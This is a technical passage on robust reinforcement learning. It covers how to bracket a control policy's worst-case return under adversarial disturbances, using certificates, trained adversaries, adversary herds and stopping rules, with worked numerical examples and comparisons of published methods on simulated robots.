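The difficulty comes from the number of shared unknowns. With only one, such as a friction coefficient, a tester can try a thousand values and keep the worst. Each value gives an upper bound on V(π), as any other adversary would, and if the return changes smoothly, the lowest of these bounds will be close to V(π). With twenty, trying ten values for each means testing 10²⁰ combinations.

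The rectangular version of such a problem is at least as pessimistic, so it still gives a lower bound on the true worst-case return. Suppose the return over two trials is u(1 − u), where u has the same unknown value, between 0.3 and 0.6, in both trials. The true worst case is u = 0.3, with a return of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In the rectangular version, u can differ between trials, so the exact recursion uses 0.3 in the first and 0.6 in the second and finds a return of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

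### A linear system with a known worst case

Linear systems have exact answers even though their states are continuous. Take a state x that should stay at zero, a controller that removes half of any deviation at each step, and a disturbance w:

x′ = 0.5x + w

Control engineers describe such a system by its amplification, the root-mean-square size of x divided by that of w over a long run. If w is white noise with variance 1, the variance v of the state settles where v = 0.25v + 1, so v = 4/3 and the amplification is about 1.15. If w equals 1 at every step, the state settles where x = 0.5x + 1, so x = 2 and the amplification is 2, the largest that any disturbance can produce.

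White noise therefore understates the worst amplification by a factor of 1.7. The factor is larger for systems that recover more slowly. For x′ = 0.9x + w, the amplification is 2.3 under white noise and 10 under a constant push, because steady disturbances accumulate and random ones mostly cancel.

The same system becomes a simple disturbance game if the adversary can choose any w between −1 and 1, the reward is −x², the starting state is x = 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. Always pushing with full force in the same direction makes |x| as large as possible at every step, so it is a best response, and the robust value is −30.6. An adversary that pushes with full force in a random direction at each step brings the return to −11.6, so its inner-maximization error is 19.

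A tester should run the adversary-training code on cases like this before using it on a robot. If the code reaches −12 when the answer is −30.6, the tester learns within minutes that its settings or implementation are wrong. In this case, a constant push of size w lowers the policy's return by 30.6w², which is flat at w = 0, so an adversary whose network starts with outputs near zero gets almost no gradient at first. The tester can also run the code on twenty independent copies of x, where the robust value is twenty times −30.6, to see how quickly its results get worse as the number of disturbances grows. Success on these cases is only weak evidence that the code will find the worst case for a walking robot, whose dynamics are much harder to search.

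The exact solution used for comparison must be for the same game. Linear problems with quadratic costs often have an exact solution through the Riccati recursion, which computes a matrix for each step, working backward from the last. Hafsi and colleagues compare their learned controller with a Riccati solution for an adversary that may move the noise anywhere but is penalized for moving it. Their own adversary has a fixed budget and may only reweight a set of recorded noise samples. Because the two games differ, a difference between their values would not measure an adversary's error, and the paper rightly treats the comparison as a check on the shape of the solution.

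### A lower bound from the actions an attacker can cause

For observation attacks, one route to a lower bound ignores the false observations and considers only the actions they lead to. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, the paper that introduced WocaR-RL, write A_adv(s) for the set of actions that the policy takes under some allowed false observation of state s. They then define an update, the worst-attack Bellman operator, for a function Q of states and actions:

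(T Q)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

The expectation is over the next state s′. Under this operator, the attacker chooses the most harmful available action at the next step and every step after. If Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most d everywhere, they differ by at most γd after one update, so repeated updates converge to a single function. That function gives the exact worst case for a deterministic policy.

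Lowering Q everywhere also never raises T Q. Repeated updates that start from the lowest possible return (the smallest reward divided by 1 − γ) therefore rise towards the robust value without passing it, so stopping early still gives a valid lower bound. Starting from a high guess and stopping early overstates the robust value.

Computing A_adv exactly is hard for a neural network policy, so Liang and colleagues use convex relaxation to bound each action coordinate. The actions within these bounds form a set that contains A_adv. The minimum over this set cannot exceed the minimum over A_adv, so it is a lower bound on the worst case.

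The bound can be loose because the slack at each step adds up. Suppose a robot always stays in the same state and its normal action earns 1 per step. An attacker can actually cause an action that earns 0.8, but the relaxation also admits one that earns 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the return is 10 without an attack and 8 under the worst attack, and the lower bound is 5. With γ = 0.99, the same slack per step puts the bound 30 below the true worst case.

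This argument requires the exact expectation and an update at every state and action. WocaR-RL instead trains a neural network, the worst-attack critic, on sampled transitions, and the network's errors can make the estimate too high or too low. For continuous actions, the method also searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, and the training target is too high if the search stops at a milder action. The relaxation pushes the estimate down and the other two errors can push it up, so the trained critic's output is not a guaranteed bound on V(π) in either direction.

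Liang and colleagues compare the critic with the policy's actual return under the PA-AD attack during training. The two follow the same trend on a walking robot and on the four-legged robot, but on different scales because the method normalizes rewards. This makes the critic useful as a training signal, but PA-AD is itself a trained attacker and may fall short of the worst case.

An estimate can also look pessimistic and still lie above the robust value. The planning method of Herremans and colleagues predicts several steps ahead in a learned model, disturbs each predicted state in the direction that most lowers the ordinary value estimate, and then assumes no further disturbance. Even with a perfect model, the result is the return against one allowed adversary that stops after a few steps, so it is an upper bound on the robust value. They note that longer rollouts give lower estimates, but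 that these are not guaranteed to approach the true robust value.

### Smoothing

Smoothing-based certificates rely on adding random noise to the policy's observations. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, the distribution of observations is almost the same with or without the attack, so the attack cannot change the result much. Liang and colleagues credit the extension of this idea from classifiers to trained policies to Kumar and colleagues, who call their version policy smoothing, and to Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), whose version appears in *CROP*.

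In policy smoothing, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ for each reading. Let B be the square root of the sum of the squares of all the attacker's changes over the episode. If the return reaches some target with probability p when there is noise but no attack, then under attack it still reaches the target with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For a task with four readings, 200 steps and a budget of 0.01 per reading, B is 0.28. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the guarantee is 0.82.

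For a long robot episode, the same formula gives almost no guarantee. With the hopper's 11 readings and per-step budget of 0.075, B reaches 7.9 over 1,000 steps. Keeping B/σ at 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 7.9 on readings that normally vary by about 1, and no controller could walk with that much noise. The bound is loose partly because it also covers an attacker who uses the whole total in one step, which the per-step budget forbids.

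The CROP framework has a global method of this kind that certifies a lower bound on the total reward of a fixed-length episode. Its local method is for policies that choose the action with the highest estimated value. It certifies the actions at individual states, then searches adaptively through the episodes an attacker could still cause, which gives tighter bounds. Wu and colleagues tested policies on two Atari games, a highway driving task and the cart-pole task, all of which have few possible actions.

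A smoothing certificate applies to the policy running with the added noise, so the adversary that supplies the upper end of the bracket has to attack that noisy policy too. The tester also has to estimate p from sampled episodes. If all 1,000 test episodes succeed, the tester can claim with 99% confidence only that p is at least 0.995. With that value, the certificate guarantees better than even odds of success only against attacks with B below about 2.6σ.

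### Storage functions and reachable sets

Robust control offers a certificate that needs no added noise. A storage function S(x) assigns each state a number, which engineers can think of as stored energy, and the proof consists of an inequality that holds at every single step. For x′ = 0.5x + w, take S(x) = 2x². Multiplying out gives

x² + S(x′) = S(x) + 4w² − ½(x − 2w)²

The last term never raises the right side, so adding up the steps from x = 0 shows that the sum of x² is at most four times the sum of w² for any disturbance. The amplification therefore never exceeds 2. Equality requires x = 2w, which is the steady state under a constant push. A poorer choice, S(x) = 3x², proves only that the amplification is at most 2.19.

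For the discounted game on the same system, it is enough to find a nonnegative S such that, for every x,

S(x) ≥ x² + 0.9 max over w of S(0.5x + w)

The total discounted cost from x is then at most S(x). The function 1.9x² + 32.6 satisfies the condition, so the return from x = 0 is at least −32.6. The robust value is −30.6, so this certificate is about 6% too pessimistic. It is loose because S is limited to a multiple of x² plus a constant. Adding a multiple of |x| allows an exact fit.

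For a neural-network policy on a robot, the inequality must hold over a continuous set of states with many dimensions, so checking it at sampled states does not prove it. Solvers replace the network with simpler constraints that its units are known to satisfy, which keeps the proof valid but raises S. If no function of the chosen form passes this check, the method gives no bound, even though the policy may be robust.

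Reachability analysis computes, for each step, a set containing every state the system could be in under any allowed disturbance. Adding up the lowest reward in each set gives a lower bound on the return. The method can also prove that a robot never enters a forbidden region. In the linear game, if x lies between −r and r, the next state lies within 0.5r + 1 of zero. Applying this bound repeatedly from r = 0 gives the exact robust value of −30.6, because the constant push reaches the edge of every set.

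With more dimensions, the sets become too large. For example, suppose a two-dimensional state turns by 45 degrees and shrinks by a fifth at every step, with no disturbance. A program that stores the set as an upright square has to enclose the turned square in a new upright one that is √2 times as wide. The stored square therefore grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.41 = 1.13 per step. After 20 steps it is almost 12 times its original width, although the true state has shrunk to about 1% of its starting size. More flexible shapes reduce this growth but take more computation. Even exact sets can give a loose bound, because the worst states at two successive steps may belong to different episodes.

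### Why an unfinished dual search errs safely

For Wasserstein budgets there is a second search, called the dual, which makes the policy look less robust when it stops early, whereas an unfinished adversary makes it look more robust. Hafsi and colleagues build their method on it. It replaces the choice of a whole distribution with the choice of one number, a price λ that nature pays for each unit of distance:

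D(λ) = Σ P₀(x′) min over y of [ V(y) + λ c(x′, y) ] − λb

Here P₀ is the simulator's distribution over next states x′, c(x′, y) is the distance from x′ to y, b is the budget and V(y) is the value of landing in y, including the step's reward.

Every penalty rate λ ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on the worst case. An allowed plan for moving probability covers an average distance of at most b, so adding a penalty of λ per unit of distance and then subtracting λb cannot raise the plan's expected value. Choosing the y that minimizes the value plus the penalty for each x′ cannot raise it either. The λ that gives the largest bound gives the exact worst case.

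For the robot that may stumble, the robust value of the action is 6.5, and the dual gives:

| Price λ | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound D(λ) | 2.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

A coarse grid that tries only even prices gives 6.2. A search on nature's side that moves the stumbling probability to fallen and then stops gives 8.0. Both searches are unfinished, but the true value must lie between their results.

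We can also bound the grid's error. Raising λ by h lowers D by at most bh, so if the grid has a point at most h above the λ that maximizes D, the result is at most bh too low. With b = 0.5 and a spacing of 2, this bound is 1, and the actual error is 0.3. Errors do not grow as the recursion works backwards, so their total over an episode is at most bh times the number of steps. Because D is concave, a solver can narrow down the best λ with a few dozen evaluations instead of a fine grid.

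An incomplete search over λ can only make the result too low, which is safe, but the minimum over y has to be complete. If the state is continuous and the program looks for y by gradient descent or on a grid, it may miss the worst state, and the result is then too high. The estimate is also too high on average when a program estimates D from a batch of simulated next states and picks the λ that gives the highest value on that same batch. Choosing λ on one batch and evaluating it on another removes this bias.

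The practical training algorithm of Hafsi and colleagues uses sampled next states and neural-network value estimates, so its output may be above or below the true value. Their exact method for finite problems avoids both sources of error.

### Reading a wide bracket

Suppose an operator needs a return of at least 1,000 under every allowed disturbance. A bracket from 1,200 to 2,900 is wide, but it shows that the policy meets the requirement, because the certified lower bound is above 1,000. A bracket from 300 to 700 shows that the policy fails, because an adversary has pushed its return down to 700. A bracket from 300 to 2,900 leaves the question open. The midpoint of a bracket has no special meaning, so a report should give both ends.

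The tester can find out which end of the interval is loose by trying to tighten each one. If a tighter relaxation or a richer storage function raises the lower end from 300 to 900, much of the width came from the certificate. If more adversaries, with different attacks, lower the upper end, the search was too weak. If neither end moves, the cause of the width remains unknown. Certificates usually get looser as networks and episodes grow, so a low certified bound for a simulated robot is weak evidence that the policy is fragile.

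The tester can also compute the bracket at several disturbance budgets, starting from zero, where both ends should equal the undisturbed return apart from sampling noise. Raising the budget in small steps then shows where the ends separate. If the bracket is narrow up to 0.02 and very wide at 0.075, the tester knows the policy's robust value almost exactly at 0.02 but has little more than an upper bound at 0.075. A bracket that is already wide near zero suggests a bug or a certificate too crude for the policy.

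Brackets also allow cautious comparisons between policies. If policy A's bracket has a lower end of 900 and a newly trained adversary reduces policy B's return to 700, A is more robust than B at that budget, however wide the brackets are. If the brackets overlap, the ranking by found worst case may be wrong.

Occasionally an adversary forces a return below the certified bound. If the gap exceeds sampling noise, either one of the calculations has a bug or they apply to different games, for example because the certificate covers only the policy's mean action.

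## Ways to reduce the error during training

If a training adversary is weak, an engineer can make it search more thoroughly, train several adversaries at once, or replace it with an estimate of the worst case. Each option takes extra computation, and training against a stronger adversary can also produce a worse policy.

### More updates, and where they start

The simplest change is to give the adversary more updates for each policy update. In the one-setting game used earlier, the best policy is θ = 2, with a robust value of 2. When the adversary started each search at 0 and got halfway to its best response, training settled at θ = 4, where the robust value is 0. If a second update covers half of the remaining distance, training settles at θ = 2.67, where the robust value is 1.78. With a third such update, it settles at θ = 2.29, where the robust value is 1.96.

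The first extra adversary update helps most, but each one takes about the same time. If the extra time that Andam and colleagues measured for alternating training covers one adversary update per policy update, five per policy update would make training take almost seven times as long as PPO. Training can start with few updates and add more later to save some of this time, as the tolerance schedules of Wang and colleagues do.

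An adversary can also learn too fast. *Taming the Adversary* warns that in RARL the adversary may converge before the policy does, which leads to very aggressive disturbances and unstable training.

The starting point of each search matters. If the adversary starts each search from its last position instead of returning to 0, one update per turn is enough in this game. The policy moves in small steps, the adversary catches up, and both settle at 2.

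Continuing to train the same adversary fails when it has settled on the wrong disturbance. In the earlier example, a robot leans against a north wind. The wind w runs from −1 (south) to 1 (north), x is how far the robot leans against the north wind, and the return is 100 − 40(w − x)². When x = 0.5, the north wind leaves a return of 90 and the south wind leaves 10. An adversary at w = 1 stays there because any small decrease in w raises the return, so its error is 80. A new adversary that starts at a random wind and follows the gradient reaches the south wind 75% of the time.

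Restarting the adversary at every policy update would take far too long. If a new adversary needs 3% of the policy's training time, as in the humanoid games, ten restarts would add about 30% to that time. It is safer to keep the old adversary, train a new one beside it, and use whichever lowers the return more. Apart from noise, the worst case found is then at least as severe as the one found by continuing to train the old adversary alone.

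### A group of adversaries

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, train a herd of ten adversaries that push a robot as in RARL. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy against all ten adversaries and estimate each return.
2. Update the three adversaries that cause the lowest returns, and leave the other seven unchanged.
3. Estimate all ten returns again.
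4. Update the policy on episodes against the three adversaries that now do the most harm.

If every estimate used a full batch of episodes, a round would need 23 batches, compared with two when one policy and one adversary each get one update.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the worst adversary in a fixed set is within ε of the true worst case for every policy. Two adversaries are ε-close if their returns differ by at most ε against every policy. The theorem requires that no two members of the set are ε-close and that every adversary outside the set is ε-close to a member. This part is sound. They also conclude that the set needs only about r/ε members, where r is the largest difference between two adversaries' returns. But the theorem gives r/ε as a minimum size, so it does not show that a set of that size is enough.

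The formula can give far too few adversaries. Suppose there are 1,024 push sequences and 1,024 policies, and each policy returns 0 against a different sequence and 100 against all the others. Then r is 100, and the formula gives two adversaries for an accuracy of 50. But a herd that lacks any one sequence overstates some policy's worst case by 100, so it needs all 1,024 to reach that accuracy.

A second theorem covers adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has a 1% chance of landing close enough to the best response, 299 draws give a 95% chance that at least one does. But the theorem assumes that this chance shrinks only in proportion to the allowed error. With ten parameters, halving the allowed distance typically divides the chance by about 1,000, and the networks in the experiments have more than 100,000 parameters.

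Dong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can build these sets in practice, so they train their adversaries instead. They also prove that a herd of perfectly trained adversaries has the same solution as one perfectly trained adversary, so any benefit of a herd must come from a better search.

The evidence for that benefit comes from experiments in which each finished policy was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it, with ten random seeds. The table gives the mean normalized return under these new adversaries.

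| Robot | No adversary in training | One adversary (RARL) | Ten, sampled equally | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Two-legged runner | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

These policies were trained with TRPO. With PPO, the herd still led on the runner and the walker, but RARL matched it on the hopper, 0.88 to 0.87. The runner's score of 0.51 under PPO has a standard deviation of 0.43, so its results varied widely across policies or attacks. The scores are means, so the lowest return in each test may be much lower.

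When Dong and colleagues updated all ten adversaries in each round instead of the worst three, the hopper's score under new adversaries fell from 0.84 to 0.63. The resulting policy even did badly against the worst adversary in its own herd.

Part of the remaining error arises because the ten adversaries share the same inputs, network design and learning algorithm, so they can all miss the same failure. The policy's objective, the average of the three worst returns, also differs from the robust value. If those returns are 100, 900 and 1,000, a policy change that makes them 0, 1,100 and 1,200 raises the average from 667 to 767 but lowers the worst case from 100 to 0. Dong and colleagues chose the average to keep one unrealistic adversary from dominating training.

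### Keeping every adversary found

A policy trained only against the latest adversary can keep cycling between the same strategies. In the wind game, the best reply is x = 1 to a north wind and x = −1 to a south wind, and each gets a return of −60 in the opposite wind. If training keeps both winds and always uses the one that gives the policy the lower return, the policy settles at x = 0, where its return is at least 60 in any wind.

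An engineer can turn this into a loop:

1. Train the policy against every adversary in a pool, including one that does nothing.
2. Freeze the policy and train new adversaries against it.
3. If the strongest new adversary lowers the return clearly below the worst result in the pool, add it and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, leave the loop and test the policy with a larger search.

The pool's error is at least as large as the drop in step 3. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* describes similar training for AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, in which "exploiter" agents learned to beat the current version. The pool should keep older opponents, because the humanoid victim of Gleave and colleagues got worse against normal opponents after retraining against only the latest adversary.

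Each round requires training new adversaries, and the pool grows. Training only against the worst few members, as the herd does, limits the computation. The loop cannot remove a failure that none of the new adversaries finds.

### Estimates that need no adversary

Other methods, such as WocaR-RL, estimate the worst case from the policy's own episodes. WocaR-RL trains its policy to favour actions that its worst-attack critic rates highly. It needs fewer simulated episodes than SA-ATLA and spent half as long on simulation in timings by Andam and colleagues, but it spent more time on optimization and took about as long overall. The remaining error comes from the critic, which can overestimate or underestimate the worst case.

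For action disturbances, the set of actions an adversary can cause is known exactly, so no relaxation is needed. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add a shift δ of at most b to each action coordinate. Their operator is

(T Q)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over |δ| ≤ b of E Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

The outer expectation is over the next state s′, and the inner expectation is over the policy's next action a′. The minimum is outside the inner expectation, so the adversary chooses a shift before the policy samples its action. Repeated updates converge to the policy's value against the best such adversary, without training an adversary.

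A neural network approximates Q, and projected gradient descent searches for δ. Either can be wrong. Part of the search error is easy to check on robots with few actions. If Q is nearly linear in δ, the worst shift is at a corner of the allowed box, which has only eight corners for the hopper's three actions and 256 for a four-legged robot with eight actions.

An attack built on this critic was much stronger than one built on an ordinary critic. A four-legged robot trained with TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, had a return of 719 under the new critic's attack, compared with 3,435 under the ordinary critic's. Nie and colleagues then trained policies on a weighted mix of ordinary and worst-case value. On the hopper, these policies had a return of 2,575 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,473 for PPO. Their undisturbed return was also higher, at 3,413 compared with 3,180.

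The gain was much smaller for the TD3 runner, from 2,941 to 3,228, with standard errors above 400 on both scores. The strongest attack in these tests uses the same operator as the defence, so a policy could do well against it because its critic and the attack's critic make similar mistakes. A learned adversary would be a better test.

Advis, the method of Andam and colleagues, uses importance sampling, which reuses episodes from one policy to estimate the return of another. It works as follows:

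1. Use convex relaxation to bound how far a false observation can move the policy's mean action.
2. For each recorded action that did better than expected, compute its lowest probability within those bounds. For every other action, compute the highest.
3. Divide this worst-case probability by the probability with which the policy took the action.
4. Multiply these ratios over the steps of an episode, and weight the episode's return by the product.

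The products of these ratios vary widely over long episodes. If the ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.05, then 1,000 weighted episodes of 100 steps carry about as much information as eight unweighted ones. With 20 steps, they carry about as much as 380. Andam and colleagues therefore use short windows of each episode and truncate the largest weights, but this misses harm that builds up over a longer time.

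Step 2 also chooses a separate worst mean for each action, so the worst-case probabilities need not add up to 1. With one action coordinate and a mean that can move half a standard deviation either way, they add up to anything from 0.62 to 1.40, depending on which actions count as good. The estimate therefore does not exactly describe any real adversary. Estimators that divide by the sum of the weights correct the overall scale and generally did better in the tests, especially against the strongest attacks.

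With similar batch sizes, Advis took 1.4 times as long as PPO, the shortest time of any robust method timed. It did well in the large test described earlier but had the lowest undisturbed return on the hopper. On the walker, it beat SA-Reg when the score averaged only the strongest 2% of attackers, but not when the average covered more of them.

### What a strong adversary costs

In Li and colleagues' experiments, training against the worst case lowered the undisturbed return by 32% on the hopper, 56% on the walker, 72% on the runner and 68% on the four-legged robot. An operator who rarely meets strong disturbances might reasonably prefer the ordinary policies, despite their much lower worst-case scores.

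Adversarial training sometimes lowers both the undisturbed return and the return under attack. Nie and colleagues trained TD3 policies against learned action adversaries, using the approach of *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. On the runner, the undisturbed return fell from 9,745 to 1,461, and the return under the strongest attack fell from 2,941 to 676. On the hopper and the walker, the return under the strongest attack improved.

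Li and colleagues trace the loss to poor stationary points, policies that no small change improves. A strong adversary lowers the training objective only a little where the policy is robust and a lot where it is fragile. Suppose small training steps lead through four versions of a policy, with undisturbed returns of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and worst-case returns of 9, 2, 5 and 38. Training that starts at the first version against a full-strength adversary stays there, because the next step lowers the worst-case return from 9 to 2. A milder adversary that reduces the returns to 9, 14, 22 and 39 lets training reach the fourth version, which also has the highest worst-case return. In their example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor stationary point.

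If no allowed disturbance changes which action is best, one policy has both the best undisturbed return and the best robust value, so any loss must come from training. But if a disturbance can make two states that need different actions look alike, no policy can be right in both, and some loss is unavoidable. For a walking robot, it is hard to check whether any allowed disturbance changes the best action.

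The scores also do not separate the loss caused by the adversary's strength from the loss caused by its mistakes. An inexact adversary can lead training to a poor policy too, as happens in the one-setting game at θ = 4.

### Adjusting the adversary's strength

In the bilevel method of Li and colleagues, the adversary looks for the allowed false observation that most changes the policy's action distribution, instead of trying to lower the return. The policy maximizes its return against that adversary. Compared with worst-case training, changing only the adversary's goal raised the undisturbed return by 75% to 156% on the four robots. It also raised the lowest return under six attacks by 4% on the hopper and by 61% to 209% on the other three.

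The full method adds some ordinary training. The next table gives the undisturbed return, then the lowest return under the six attacks, for the median of 17 training runs.

| Robot | PPO | Worst-case training | SA-PPO | WocaR-RL | Bilevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
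| Runner | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Four-legged robot | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,069 / 1,830 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Li and colleagues justify the new goal by proving that when a gradient attack on the return slightly changes the policy's action distribution, the return falls by at least a constant times that change. This theorem covers only attacks that already target the return. It does not show that the observation with the largest effect on the action does the most harm, so this adversary's worst case can still be far too mild. The search for that observation uses Langevin dynamics, so it can also get stuck at the true observation if its noise term is faulty, as in the SA-PPO code.

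*Taming the Adversary*, from March 2026, keeps the adversary's force limit but changes its objective. The adversary maximizes the policy's total discounted cost divided by the total discounted square of the disturbance, so it gains from a larger push only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the square of the push.

The linear system from the previous section shows how much this can weaken the adversary. A constant push of size w produces a cost of 30.6w², and its discounted square is 10w², so the ratio is 3.06 for any w. If the starting state adds a cost that the push does not affect, the ratio is highest for tiny pushes, although the true worst case is a full-force push. The training code adds 1 to both denominators, so in this example the adversary shrinks its push only if the added cost is above about 2.

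The experiments used a cart that balances either one pole or two linked poles, with 20 training seeds per method. With two poles and a constant sideways force of 4, the ratio method's mean cost was 2.63 and RARL's was 5.13. The ratio method let the poles fall in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for the main comparison methods. With one pole, it did worse than RARL both without a force (1.91 against 0.59) and under the largest force (34.1 against 28.5).

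The tests replaced the trained adversaries with constant forces or changes to the masses. A constant push is the worst disturbance in the linear system, so it is a harder test than random noise, but the worst force on two linked poles probably varies over time. These results are therefore weak evidence about the robust value of either method.

### Weak on purpose and weak by accident

The bilevel adversary, the ratio adversary and the average over the three worst members of a herd are deliberately weaker than the true worst case. An engineer may accept this because training against a full-strength adversary produced a poor policy. When an adversary is weak because it stopped learning too early, nobody knows how weak it is or against which policies.

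An adversary can be both undertrained and limited to too small a budget, and tests can separate the two problems. Suppose training uses a budget of 0.03, but the policy must cope with 0.075. The policy's return is 2,600 against the training adversary, 2,000 against new adversaries with a budget of 0.03, and 900 against new adversaries with a budget of 0.075. The training adversary therefore missed the worst case for its own budget by at least 600 points, and the larger budget lowers the worst return found by another 1,100. More adversary training can remove the 600-point error, but the other 1,100 points depend on the choice of budget.

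The final test should use the full disturbance budget and adversaries rewarded only for lowering the return, whether the training adversary was weak by design or by accident. Otherwise, a policy trained against a weak adversary looks robust because the test adversary was weak too.

### When to stop

Training usually stops after a fixed number of steps, or when the return against the training adversary levels off. A rising return against a weak adversary can hide a falling robust value, so regular tests with fresh adversaries are a better basis for stopping:

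1. Before training, set the full disturbance budget, the number of tests and a tolerance, such as ten tests and 200 points.
2. At each test, freeze a copy of the policy and train 20 fresh adversaries with randomly drawn settings. Add the current training adversary as a candidate, keep the strongest, and score it on new episodes.
3. If the training adversary should be at full strength but its return is more than 200 points above this score, keep training. Give the adversary more updates, restart it, or add the new adversary to the pool.
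4. Stop when three tests in a row have failed to beat the best earlier score by 200 points and the gap in step 3 is within tolerance. For a deliberately weakened adversary, only the first condition applies.
5. Take the saved policies with the best few scores and test them again with a much larger search, including attacks that the regular tests did not use.

The tolerance has to be larger than the noise in the scores. If returns have a standard deviation of 1,500, a score from 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 47, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 67. Each test should also use the same number of adversaries, since a larger search would lower the score even if the policy had not changed.

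Andam and colleagues used a similar first filter when they tuned their defences, testing each policy against 20 randomly drawn adversaries before the full search. Twenty draws have a 64% chance of including at least one of the strongest 5% of settings. Their attackers took an average of 36 CPU-minutes each, so one test takes about 12 CPU-hours. Ten tests take about 120 CPU-hours, or 9% of the time their full search took for each defence.

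The rule can still stop too early or choose the wrong policy. The scores may rise because the policy's failures have become harder for the same 20-adversary search to find, which is why the last step uses different attacks. If every candidate scores far lower in that larger search than it did before, the engineer should add the new adversaries to the pool and resume training.
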